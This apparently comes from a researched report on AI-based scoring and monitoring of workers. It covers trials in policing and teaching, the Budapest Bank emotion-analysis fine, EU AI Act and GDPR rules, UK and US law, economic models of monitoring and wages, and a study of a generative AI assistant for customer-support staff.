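Researchers from the University of South Carolina and Clemson University report that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% over six months among 220 officers in Aurora, Colorado, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. Aurora was also under a consent decree, so this may be one of the same two trials rather than additional evidence. The city let its one-year, $250,000 contract with Truleo expire before the results came out.

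A fall in swearing and insults is an improvement for the people officers deal with. A higher professionalism rating is weaker evidence of improvement if it comes from the same software that gives officers feedback. Officers may learn to recite a reason for every stop without treating anyone better, just as call-centre workers learn to say "sorry".

A trial in three Arizona police agencies therefore included outcomes that don't depend on the software's ratings. Michael White and Aili Malm of Arizona State University set out to measure complaints, injuries, arrests and use of force, according to Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*. Use of force fell significantly in one of the three agencies, Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses of all three together, but those results were sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes at once. *Putting Police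 Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent tests of its claimed benefits and democratic approval before police use it.

Police recordings can also be useful without anyone rating individual officers. In Oakland, California, researchers used them to evaluate a training course in procedural justice, which teaches officers to treat people fairly and explain their decisions. According to the University of Michigan's *Police body cams can measure effects of officer communication training*, officers spoke more respectfully to drivers during traffic stops after the course. If the software misjudges some stops, the estimate may be less precise, but the errors don't go on any officer's record.

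### Three trials of feedback to teachers

The most detailed controlled evidence outside call centres comes from teaching. Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University and colleagues have run several randomised trials in which software transcribed lessons and gave teachers feedback on how they talked with students. The table shows three.

| Setting | Teachers | What the feedback encouraged | Change in that practice | Other results |
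|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online programming course, 2021 | 1,136 volunteers | Building on students' ideas | +7% | Weak evidence that students completed more assignments |
| Schools in Utah, 2022–23 | 224 maths and science teachers | Questions that probe students' thinking | +20% | No clear change in how much students talked or reasoned aloud |
| Online maths tutoring, 2024 | 1,030 volunteers | Inviting and building on learners' ideas | +8% to 9% | 15% more reasoning by learners, but no clear change in practice-test results |

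*Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the first trial, in which each instructor taught about ten students in weekly online classes for five weeks. All the instructors could open their feedback through an inconspicuous link on the course website, and a random half also got weekly email reminders. About 71% of those who got reminders looked at their feedback at least once, compared with 18% of the others.

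The email reminders increased the targeted practice by 7% on average, although they led only about 54% of recipients to look at the feedback. If the reminders affected teaching only by getting instructors to look at the feedback, the effect on the instructors who did so because of them was about 13% (7/0.54). The extra responses were mostly follow-up questions, which teachers regard as better practice than repeating what a student has just said.

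The Utah trial took place in ordinary classrooms, where noise makes transcription harder. Demszky, Liu and colleagues worked with TeachFX, whose app records and analyses lessons, and reported the results in *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers' Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*. All the teachers got the app's usual report, and one group also got feedback on "focusing questions", which ask students to explain their thinking, such as "What do you mean by the angle of the line?" That group asked 4.6 more of these questions an hour than the control group, which averaged 22.6.

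This is a substantial change for a weekly email that only 53% to 65% of teachers opened. The researchers expected students to talk and reason more as a result, but found no clear sign that they did. Transcripts captured only about 41% of what students said, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

The tutoring trial in *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* covered courses for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Most of the tutors were high school students themselves. The software advised them to ask "what questions do you have?" instead of "any questions?", and three of the 17 tutors interviewed independently described making that exact change.

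Tutors in the control group did 91.5% of the talking, and feedback didn't change this. Ten of the 17 tutors interviewed said their greatest difficulty was getting learners to take part. If a manager scored tutors on how much their learners spoke, tutors with shy groups would score badly however well they taught. A Co-op worker faces the same problem if the software scores calls on whether the caller sounds reassured by the end.

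### Private feedback or a score for managers

In the programming course, the feedback page told instructors that only they could see the results and that nobody would use them for evaluation. *Feedback from an AI-driven tool improves teaching, research finds* (2023) quotes a comparison of the tool to a fitness tracker, which gives people information for their own benefit.

Teachers at Multiverse, a British apprenticeship company, have had a much worse experience. In IBTimes UK's *AI Is Now Rating Teachers at a UK Firm on Filler Words* (2026), staff say a system called Compass has caused anxiety by flagging pauses, filler words and alleged digressions in their online lessons. Like the Co-op, Multiverse says its software provides development advice and doesn't make employment decisions.

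The content of the feedback may explain part of the difference. The Stanford tools mostly showed teachers examples of something they had done well and suggested doing it more often, whereas Compass flags faults. Some of these may not be faults. Teachers often pause after a question to let students think, and TeachFX reports this "wait time" as useful information about a lesson. A digression may answer a student's unexpected question.

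Workers may also worry about who can see their results, even when they are promised privacy. TeachFX told the Utah teachers that their feedback was private, but three of the 13 people interviewed were hesitant because they were concerned about privacy or evaluation. An instructional coach said teachers wondered whether principals or parents could get access. Employers who want staff to trust such a promise could have the software block managers from opening individual results without the worker's permission.

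Private feedback can also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a performance score. The software in Utah was 90% accurate at telling whether a teacher's remark was a focusing question. But it found only 55% of the real ones, and 20% of the remarks it flagged were something else. If a teacher asked 20 focusing questions in a lesson, the software would find about 11, add about three false ones and report 14. A colleague who also asked 20 could easily get a count of 11 or 17 by chance.

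These errors did little harm in the trial. Teachers could ignore a wrongly flagged question, and two experienced coaches picked the best examples for the emails by hand. The comparison between the two groups used 533 weekly sets of recordings, so most of the random errors averaged out. A principal who ranked teachers by one week's count would have none of these safeguards, so software that is accurate enough to show that a training method works can still be too inaccurate to show which teacher is better.

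Feedback can change behaviour without being private, since the police trials had positive results with software that departments use to supervise officers. Supervision may work better for enforcing a clear rule, such as not insulting people, than for teaching a skill that depends on the situation. But police and teachers differ in so many ways that comparing their trials can't show how much the manager's access matters.

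The Co-op could test this more directly by giving every worker the software's feedback but letting managers see the percentage scores for only a randomly chosen half. Solicitors who don't know which half a worker is in could then review the advice in a sample of calls and client files. If the advice was just as good from workers whose scores were hidden from managers, the company could coach its staff without showing managers individual scores.

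## The Budapest Bank decision and the European Union's AI Act

In the workplaces described so far, employers or union agreements decided who could see a score and what it could affect, but the law also sets limits. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for using software to guess customers' emotions from recorded calls. The European Union has since banned most uses of such software on workers' voices.

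### What the bank did

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published an official summary of the case in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Budapest Bank recorded every customer service call. Each night its software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose from the list whom to ring back. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

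The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2022). The software also measured silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone.

The bank also used the analysis on its staff, and one purpose was to rate the quality of their work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. The official summary mentions only customers' emotions, so the software may have rated workers on things like keywords and silences without labelling their moods.

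### The bank's case and the authority's answer

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data. The bank relied on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful purpose and need the data for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its interest. The bank's stated interests were keeping customers and working more efficiently.

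The authority found that the bank had lumped these purposes together and had not seriously weighed them against people's rights. In its own impact assessment, the bank rated the processing as high-risk but offered no real remedy. The authority also thought the software too poor at detecting emotions to justify the intrusion. According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022), the authority considered such analysis justified only in rare situations, such as the treatment of some patients.

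The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable data, but each call had a number that staff could link to a customer. The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and preventing complaints but not the voice analysis. The bank said that telling callers about the software would have made the introduction to each call too long.

Customers also had no way to object. The GDPR lets people refuse direct marketing for any reason. They can also object, for reasons specific to their situation, to other processing based on legitimate interest, but the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. The authority found that the bank had breached both rights, since it regarded winning back unhappy customers as marketing. A worker who objects to a quality score has only the second, weaker right, because rating staff isn't marketing.

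The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €650,000. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. The bank also had to limit its use of employees' data to what was necessary and inform employees properly, as Lewis Silkin reports.

### Data protection rights over a score

CMS notes that the authority did not rule that analysing recorded calls is unlawful in itself, so an employer that explains a checklist to its staff and limits how it uses the results could still comply.

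Emotion analysis is harder to justify. According to CMS, the authority hinted that only free and informed consent could be a basis for processing like the bank's. European data protection authorities have long doubted that workers can consent freely, because they could lose their jobs for refusing. If other authorities followed the Hungarian authority's reasoning, which doesn't bind them, employers would have almost no legal basis for analysing workers' emotions, even without the AI Act.

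The GDPR also gives workers the right to see their personal data, including scores, and to have inaccurate data corrected. If software transcribed "date of birth" wrongly, a recording can prove the mistake. A low score for warmth is harder to correct because it's partly an opinion.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects on people. The Hungarian authority treated the bank's ranking as automated decision-making even though employees chose whom to call. Lewis Silkin calls this questionable, given the word "solely". The official summary doesn't list Article 22 among the rules the bank broke, so the decision only weakly supports applying the article to scores that managers review.

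Workers have a better argument under a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. Article 22 of the GDPR could therefore cover a bonus formula that uses the score directly, if enough money depends on it. It probably doesn't cover decisions by a manager who listens to the calls first. It is unclear whether it covers a manager who approves every score without listening.

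### The ban on inferring workers' emotions

The AI Act bans using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers employers as well as vendors and applies from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

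National market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) points out that enforcement can start only once a member state has set up its authority.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a call centre, which may not use voice recognition to track its workers' anger but may use it to track customers' anger, according to CMS's summary. The ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text or detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue.

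The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for a worker's own training if the employer doesn't share the results with those responsible for human resources, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. This condition is hard to meet in call centres where the same team leader coaches and appraises workers. Employers there would be safer if only the worker, or a trainer with no say over pay or promotion, could see the results.

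Software that infers customers' emotions from their voices will count as high-risk, which means it is legal but subject to extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a call centre that analyses tone, pitch and volume to gauge satisfaction or to decide when to pass a caller to a person. The Act also requires companies to tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them. According to the law firm Cobalt, this requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, so the bank still could not justify leaving out the notice by saying it would make introductions too long.

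The ban doesn't seem to stop an employer from using customers' emotions to score workers. An employer that rates a worker by how many of her callers sound angry at the end of a call is inferring only the customers' emotions. The worker would be marked down even when the callers were angry about something she didn't cause, such as a bill.

### Scoring workers as a high-risk use

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines include ratings of quality as well as output in this category, whether or not the ratings affect pay.

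A system stays in the high-risk category even when a manager is involved, so an EU employer couldn't rely on the Co-op's argument that its software supports staff and doesn't make decisions. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work, but not those that profile people. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), automatically evaluating someone's work performance counts as profiling.

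The draft exempts software that helps workers with their tasks, provided it isn't designed to press them for more output and flags problems only to them. Private feedback like that in the teaching trials would probably qualify. The draft also exempts systems that an employer uses only to meet an outside legal obligation. A bank could check that workers read out a compulsory notice, but would lose this exemption if it added the results to their appraisals. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

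Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks such as bias, test accuracy, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires employers to:

- follow the vendor's instructions
- assign competent people to oversee the system
- keep its logs for at least six months
- inform workers and their representatives before using it

When a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation but not to a new decision.

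These duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

Even then, many call centres may not be covered, because systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the vendor first sold that type and model, not when an employer installed it. A vendor could therefore sell an unchanged 2027 product to new customers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. Speech analytics vendors update their products often, and it isn't clear whether replacing the language model behind a checklist would be a significant change. The ban on inferring workers' emotions has no exemption for older systems.

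### Three systems under the rules

The table applies the AI Act to three ways of scoring a worker's calls, assuming that managers see the results.

| System | Banned now? | High-risk duties from December 2027? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist scored from a transcript | No | Yes, for new or significantly changed systems | Whether simple keyword rules count as AI |
| Sentiment inferred from words alone | Not in the Commission's view | Yes, for new or significantly changed systems | Whether courts will limit the ban to biometric data |
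| Anger inferred from the worker's voice | Yes | Doesn't arise, since the use is banned | How far the training exception goes |

The Act's recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so a search for "postcode" might, on its own, avoid the high-risk duties that would apply to a language model doing the same check. But the search needs a transcript, which usually comes from a trained model. The European Commission would treat linked AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so the duties may apply to the keyword search too.

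Sentiment analysis of words is the hardest of the three. Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that the Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that use biometric data, meaning data from physical or behavioural characteristics such as the voice. However, the ban doesn't mention biometric data, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts. A worker could also argue that the software got the words from a recording of her voice. The Commission's reading is the safer guide for now, but it oddly allows an employer to cut a worker's bonus because a program rated her words as negative, though not because she sounded angry.

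The EU is stricter about people who work through digital platforms. A 2024 directive bans platforms from processing personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whatever the method. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Most call-centre workers don't work through a platform, so the directive doesn't protect them. Some have similar protection through collective agreements like the one at Deutsche Telekom.

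Renaming the third system's output wouldn't help if the software still infers anger. Reporting only how a voice sounds may be different. Under the Commission's draft, counting how often television presenters smile isn't emotion recognition, but inferring their feelings from those smiles is. By the same logic, an employer could probably record that a worker raised her voice twice. A label such as "low energy" is less clear, because it could describe either the sound or the mood.

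### Britain

Britain has no AI-specific legislation and leaves AI largely to existing regulators, as Pannini and Benassi note. It has its own version of the GDPR, so employers must still have a legal basis for scoring calls and tell workers about it. Inferring anger from workers' voices would be illegal in most of the EU's call centres. A British employer could do so only if it showed that the analysis was necessary and proportionate, which is difficult but possible.

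The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British restriction on solely automated decisions. Employers can use them more widely if they inform workers and let them comment, contest the result and have a person intervene. These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Workers and employers could easily disagree about whether a manager's approval counted as meaningful involvement, especially if the manager doesn't understand the software.

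Sector regulators fill few of the gaps because they mainly protect customers. The Solicitors Regulation Authority can act if the Co-op's scoring leads to bad legal advice, but its remit doesn't cover a worker's lost bonus.

Workers can also bring claims under the Equality Act 2010, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff and bans unjustified practices that disadvantage an ethnic group. If Beth, in the earlier invented example, lost points because of an accent associated with her ethnic or national origin, she could bring a claim. She would need evidence that others in her group were affected too, which her employer holds but may never have looked for.

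### The United States

American law deals more with recording and notice than with scores. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes a patchwork of federal and state rules. Federal law allows recording if one party to the conversation consents, while some states require everyone's consent. Companies get the customer's consent by announcing that they may record the call, and workers usually have to accept recording as a condition of the job.

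Twenty-eight US states have workplace privacy laws, but the laws cover subjects as different as personal social media accounts and vehicle tracking. A Maine law enacted in 2026 requires employers to tell workers what kind of monitoring they use and why, and to disclose the monitoring in job interviews. New York requires advance notice of electronic monitoring. Illinois protects workers' personal online accounts but lets employers monitor their own systems.

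Illinois also has a biometric privacy law, under which an employee successfully sued the restaurant chain White Castle over fingerprints. The law covers voiceprints as well, but software that guesses a speaker's mood without identifying the speaker might not create a voiceprint.

None of the state laws that Gelman and colleagues discuss in detail lets workers demand that someone recheck a score. California comes closer with regulations that its privacy agency adopted in 2025. They cover software that replaces or largely replaces human decisions about matters such as pay and dismissal. Employers must notify workers before using the software and explain on request how they used it. Existing systems must comply by January 2027. As in Europe, whether the rules apply depends largely on how much of the decision a manager makes.

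Federal discrimination law applies to scores nationwide, but workers have the same difficulty getting evidence as Beth. Outside the states with extra rules, a non-union worker who thinks a score is wrong but not discriminatory has little legal recourse.

### What employers and unions object to

Employers' main complaint about the AI Act is its cost. In the recitals of the regulation amending it, EU lawmakers accepted that compliance had been more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, has also argued that existing law already covers algorithmic management well enough.

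The cost argument is strongest for small employers that use scores only for coaching. The Commission's draft classifies their systems the same way as those of a company that dismisses people over low scores, unless only the workers see the results. But the delay helps both kinds of employer equally. A narrower reform could have given coaching systems more time and kept the 2026 date for systems that affect pay or dismissal.

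Unions object that the Act is too weak. Since 2022, the European Trade Union Confederation has called for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work. The Act generally lets vendors of software that evaluates workers assess their own compliance before sale, without review by an outside body.

Pannini and Benassi want Britain to introduce stricter requirements for human oversight. The AI Act's oversight rules would partly meet that demand, but its duty to inform workers wouldn't resolve British union representatives' complaint that employers consult them too late. An employer can comply by telling workers after it has chosen the software, signed the contract and set the bonus formula, as long as it tells them before it switches the system on.

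## Wages and jobs beyond the single firm

Laws and union agreements can limit what an employer does with a score, but pay also depends on what workers could earn elsewhere and how easily the employer could do without them. In economic theory, better monitoring can either lower wages or raise them.

### Why better monitoring can lower the wage

Suppose an employer can't always tell who is working hard, and dismissal is its only punishment. If workers could walk straight into an identical job, dismissal wouldn't hurt and they would have no reason to try. The employer can prevent this by paying enough to give them something to lose. Economists call this an efficiency wage. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how high it has to be:

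w = rV + e + e(r + b)/q.

Here w is the hourly wage and e is the hourly pay that would just make up for the worker's effort. V is the value of being unemployed, including benefits and the chance of a new job, and the discount rate r converts it into a flow of income. b is the rate at which jobs end for reasons unrelated to effort, and q is the rate at which the employer catches people who shirk.

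The last term is the premium that deters shirking. A shirker saves e but risks losing the job at rate q, so a worker has no reason to shirk if q × S is at least e, where S is how much better off the worker is with the job than without it. A worker who doesn't shirk gains w − e − rV for as long as the job lasts, so S is (w − e − rV)/(r + b). Substituting this into the condition gives the formula.

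Suppose effort costs £2 an hour, r + b is 0.5 a year and rV is worth £10 an hour. If the employer takes a year on average to catch a shirker (q = 1), the premium is £1.00 and the wage is £13.00. If software cuts that time to about five weeks (q = 10), the premium is £0.10 and the wage is £12.10. The worker tries equally hard in both cases but earns 7% less with the software. In Li and Yang's model, average pay also falls as monitoring gets cheaper, though only at a single employer.

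Most of the saving comes from the first improvements. Raising q from 1 to 2 saves 50p an hour, while raising it from 10 to 20 saves 5p. Call centres already timed calls and sampled conversations before speech analytics, so they may have had little premium left to cut.

Shapiro and Stiglitz also assume that employers never dismiss a worker who is trying. If the software's mistakes lead to hard-working people being dismissed at a rate f, the premium becomes e(r + b + f)/q, because a job that may end by mistake is worth less. In the example with q = 10, one wrongful dismissal per worker every two years (f = 0.5) would double the premium to £0.20. That error rate is extreme, but the example shows that inaccurate monitoring can cost the employer money too.

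### When every employer monitors more

The example holds V fixed, which is reasonable if one company buys the software. If every employer buys it, wages elsewhere change too, and so does the value of being unemployed. For the whole labour market, the formula becomes

w = B + e + (e/q)(b/u + r),

where B is unemployment benefit and u is the unemployment rate. Low unemployment raises the wage that employers have to pay, because a dismissed worker soon finds another job.

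If B is £5 an hour, e is £2, b is 0.4, r is 0.1, q is 1 and unemployment is 10%, the wage is £15.20 an hour. If q doubles and employers don't hire anyone extra, the wage falls to £11.10. But if an hour of work is always worth £15.20 to employers, competition for workers keeps the wage there and unemployment falls to about 5%. A real labour market would be somewhere between these two cases, with lower pay and more jobs. The sizes of these effects depend on invented numbers and on every employer in the economy improving its monitoring at once, so speech analytics in call centres alone would have a much smaller effect.

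Employers can also monitor too much in this model. When a company hires more people, workers at other companies have less to fear from dismissal and need closer supervision, an effect the hiring company ignores. In a version where output rises in proportion to employment, Shapiro and Stiglitz show that a tax on monitoring would improve welfare, even though fewer people would have jobs. They don't count any dislike workers have of being watched. Including it would strengthen the case for the tax.

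### A loss of bargaining power

When employers can't see what workers are doing, they have to pay them well to trust them, which gives the workers some power. Skott and Guy (2007), in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, argue that new technology has taken some of this power from low-paid workers. Before the 1980s, for example, a truck driver's employer usually had only a vague idea where the truck was, but later it could often track the truck and even its engine by satellite. The driver needed the same skills as before but had less chance to use any slack in the schedule. Skott and Guy offer this as an illustration and don't estimate how tracking affected drivers' pay.

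Their model has two groups of workers who start out identical. Employers then get much better at monitoring one group, and the result depends on how easily they can replace one group's work with the other's. The table shows three of their simulations, with wages measured in multiples of unemployment benefit.

| How easily one group can replace the other | Wage of monitored group | Wage of other group | Unemployment in monitored group |
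|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4.45 | 4.45 | 21% |
| Fairly easily (elasticity 1) | 5.73 | 5.90 | 18% |
| Less easily (elasticity 0.5) | 4.63 | 6.73 | 19% |
| Hardly at all (elasticity 0.09) | 2.55 | 8.11 | 25% |

The monitored group works harder in all three simulations. In the first, its extra effort makes the economy productive enough for both groups to earn more. In the last, employers need the two kinds of work in nearly fixed proportions, so the extra effort creates a glut of the monitored group's work and the price of that work collapses. Skott and Guy think elasticities below 1 are the realistic ones, because studies of workers with different skill levels have produced very low estimates.

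In every simulation, closer monitoring widens the gap between the monitored workers and everybody else, though it doesn't always make the monitored workers poorer. Observers could easily mistake the gap for a reward for skill, although nobody's skills have changed.

### Why measured skill can earn more

Both models treat workers within a group as identical. If workers differ, better measurement helps the good ones prove their ability. *Performance Pay, Sorting, and Outsourcing* (2007) analyses employers with different costs of measuring output. It concludes that those with low costs introduce performance pay and attract the best workers, and that pay at these employers is higher and more variable. Good workers may later move to a salaried job, once their record has shown their ability.

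Suppose one worker resolves three problems an hour and another resolves two, and each solution is worth £6 to an employer. Employers that can't tell the workers apart pay both £15 an hour. An employer with good data can offer the stronger worker £18, which leaves the other employers with the weaker one, whom they soon pay £12. A comparison of employers would show that the one with better data pays £6 more, but average pay is still £15 because one worker's wage rose by as much as the other's fell.

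Scores can help good workers earn more elsewhere only if they measure skill and other employers believe them. Call-centre workers who leave usually can't take their recordings with them, and a new employer has little reason to trust a score from another company's software. If workers can't prove their skill to other employers, their current employer can keep most of the benefit of knowing who is good. Pay within the company will still become more unequal if it depends on the scores, as it can in the British centres where sentiment metrics reportedly change variable pay by up to 40%.

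### What call-centre pay data show

The most direct evidence comes from surveys of call-centre managers in the early 2000s, before modern speech analytics. *Employer Strategies and Wages in New Service Activities* (Batt, Nohara and Kwon, 2010) compared call centres in eight countries. Centres that monitored performance intensively paid lower wages, while those that used performance-based pay or gave workers more say in their work paid higher wages. These relationships were stronger in liberal market economies, such as the United States, than in countries with more coordinated wage-setting, though individual countries varied a lot.

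This fits both sides of the theory. Monitoring goes with lower pay, as in the efficiency-wage model, and paying for results goes with higher pay, as in the sorting model. But call centres that monitor heavily also differ from others in ways that affect wages. Subcontractors, for example, pay less and monitor more than in-house centres. Outsourced and offshore centres also compete on cost, while in-house centres typically compete on quality, according to an *ILR impact brief* by Batt, Doellgast and Kwon (2006). Holman, Frenkel and colleagues, in *Work design variation and outcomes in call centers*, found that centres serving business customers monitored less often than those serving the mass market. A company with valuable clients may pay well and monitor its staff less because both help to keep the clients.

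Outsourcing also fits the sorting model poorly. *Performance Pay, Sorting, and Outsourcing* suggests that specialist service companies may exist because they are good at measuring productivity, in which case they should attract the best people and pay them accordingly. Call-centre outsourcers measure more but pay less, and they seem to use the measurements mainly to keep costs down.

National institutions affect how much wages vary. *How Institutions and Business Strategies Affect Wages*, which covers 1,819 call centres in 15 countries, found low wage dispersion in Denmark, France and Sweden. Within most countries, pay varied with whether a centre was outsourced and which customers it served. The same speech analytics software might therefore widen pay differences more where each employer sets its own wages than where a national agreement covers everyone.

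These studies measure monitoring of all kinds, mostly by people, and none isolates the effect of speech analytics. A manager who reported "intensive" monitoring in 2004 might have meant listening to ten calls a month.

Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages through 'surveillance pay'* reviewed 500 vendors of AI for managing workers and judged 20 of them (4%) highly likely to sell systems that use surveillance data to set pay. That count doesn't show what happened to wages, or even how many employers use these systems, since one large vendor can supply thousands of employers and a small one may have hardly any customers.

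### Monitoring and turnover

Closer monitoring also goes with higher turnover. *An Employment Systems Approach to Turnover* (Center for Advanced Human Resource Studies, 2012) summarises Rosemary Batt and Alexander Colvin's results from two national surveys of American call centres, one covering telecoms centres in 1998 and the other covering all industries in 2003. Centres with intensive monitoring and commission-based pay had more resignations and dismissals. Centres with higher relative pay, pensions and internal promotion had fewer of both. Customers were less satisfied where turnover was high, even when it came from dismissals, which are supposed to remove weaker staff.

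The surveys can't establish the summary's claim that monitoring leads to turnover. Turnover could also lead to monitoring, because a centre with many new staff has good reason to check on them. Shapiro and Stiglitz's basic model doesn't predict the extra dismissals, because nobody shirks in equilibrium and so nobody is dismissed for it. Real employers do dismiss workers, perhaps because workers differ in ability or because the monitoring is sometimes wrong.

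Higher turnover can offset much of what an employer saves on wages. In the example above, cutting the premium by 90p an hour saves the employer about £1,600 a year on someone who works 1,800 hours. Industry estimates cited in a customer support study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond put the cost of losing a worker at $10,000 to $20,000. If closer monitoring led ten more workers in every hundred to leave each year, the extra departures would cost the employer $1,000 to $2,000 a year for each job in the centre.

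### An assistant trained on the best workers

Employers can also use recorded conversations to help workers while they talk to customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied an assistant that did this for 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American software company and its subcontractors. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, handled technical problems by text chat rather than by phone.

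The assistant used a language model from OpenAI's GPT family. The assistant's developer trained the model further on the company's past chats, labelled by how long they took, whether they solved the problem and whether the worker was a "top" performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents. The suggestions were visible only to the worker, who could ignore them. Workers followed 38% of them on average.

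The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Each worker needed a three-hour training session, and only two people could give it, so members of the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's results with the change among workers who didn't yet have the assistant, adjusting for experience. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but the estimate was similar for 22 workers from an earlier randomised pilot.

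Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, an increase of 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Newspapers often quote 14%, the figure in the 2023 version of the study. Chats became about four minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customers' ratings and the share of problems solved barely changed on average.

The gains went mostly to weaker and newer workers. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The best workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied, perhaps because these workers accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing better responses themselves.

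Some of the improvement came from learning. When the system was down, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was mainly true of workers who had followed its advice closely. Outages were rare and didn't happen at random, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The assistant may also have made the job more bearable. Customers wrote more politely, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Among workers with less than six months' experience, attrition was about 10 percentage points below the usual 25%. That estimate is less reliable than the productivity result, because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay. Still, it contrasts with the surveys that link monitoring to more resignations.

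### What happens to pay when methods are copied

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages. Managers told them that bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical worker's take-home pay, and believed the assistant had probably raised those bonuses. They also said that employers commonly raise targets when too many workers reach them.

An invented example shows how much the target matters. Suppose workers get £10 an hour plus £2 for each problem they resolve. A weaker worker resolves 1.4 problems an hour without the assistant and 1.9 with it. A stronger worker resolves 2.6 either way. The employer may keep the £2 rate, or cut it so that the two workers' bonuses total the same as before.

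| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | £12.80 | £15.20 | £2.40 |
| Assistant, same bonus rate | £13.80 | £15.20 | £1.40 |
| Assistant, same bonus budget | £13.38 | £14.62 | £1.24 |

The assistant narrows the gap in both cases. But if the employer keeps its bonus budget fixed, the stronger worker loses 58p an hour even though her work is no worse, partly because the software has passed on her methods to colleagues.

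The same recordings can be used in ways that affect pay gaps differently. Scoring reveals differences between workers and may widen the gaps, while a live assistant makes workers' performance more similar and may narrow them. Employers can use both at once. They may also pay less for experience if newcomers using the software catch up within two months.

Top workers have little reason to keep inventing better answers if everyone else soon gets them for free. In the study, the best workers came to follow the AI's suggestions as often as others did, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The software could eventually run short of good new examples, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline during the study. They suggest paying workers for contributions to training data. One manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled workers review the AI's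 suggestions and write better ones, which makes contributing a task that an employer can pay for.

### Call-centre jobs in three countries

If workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, the researchers estimate that the company can handle the same number with about 12% fewer hours. Employment stays the same only if customers bring about 15% more problems. Some customers would bring more, since long waits put people off asking for help.

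*The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports industry figures showing that call-centre jobs in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. That total probably includes other outsourced office work, because Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, earlier gave a figure of 1.84 million for the whole outsourcing industry. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI has made customer service cheaper, so companies are buying more of it.

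Slok's isn't the only possible explanation for the growth in Philippine call-centre jobs. Rogelberg puts Filipino call-centre wages at about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an American average of $2,866, so companies might have moved work there even without AI. Language tools may also have made the work easier to move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language does. If some of the new jobs moved from the United States, growth in the Philippines couldn't show that the worldwide total had risen.

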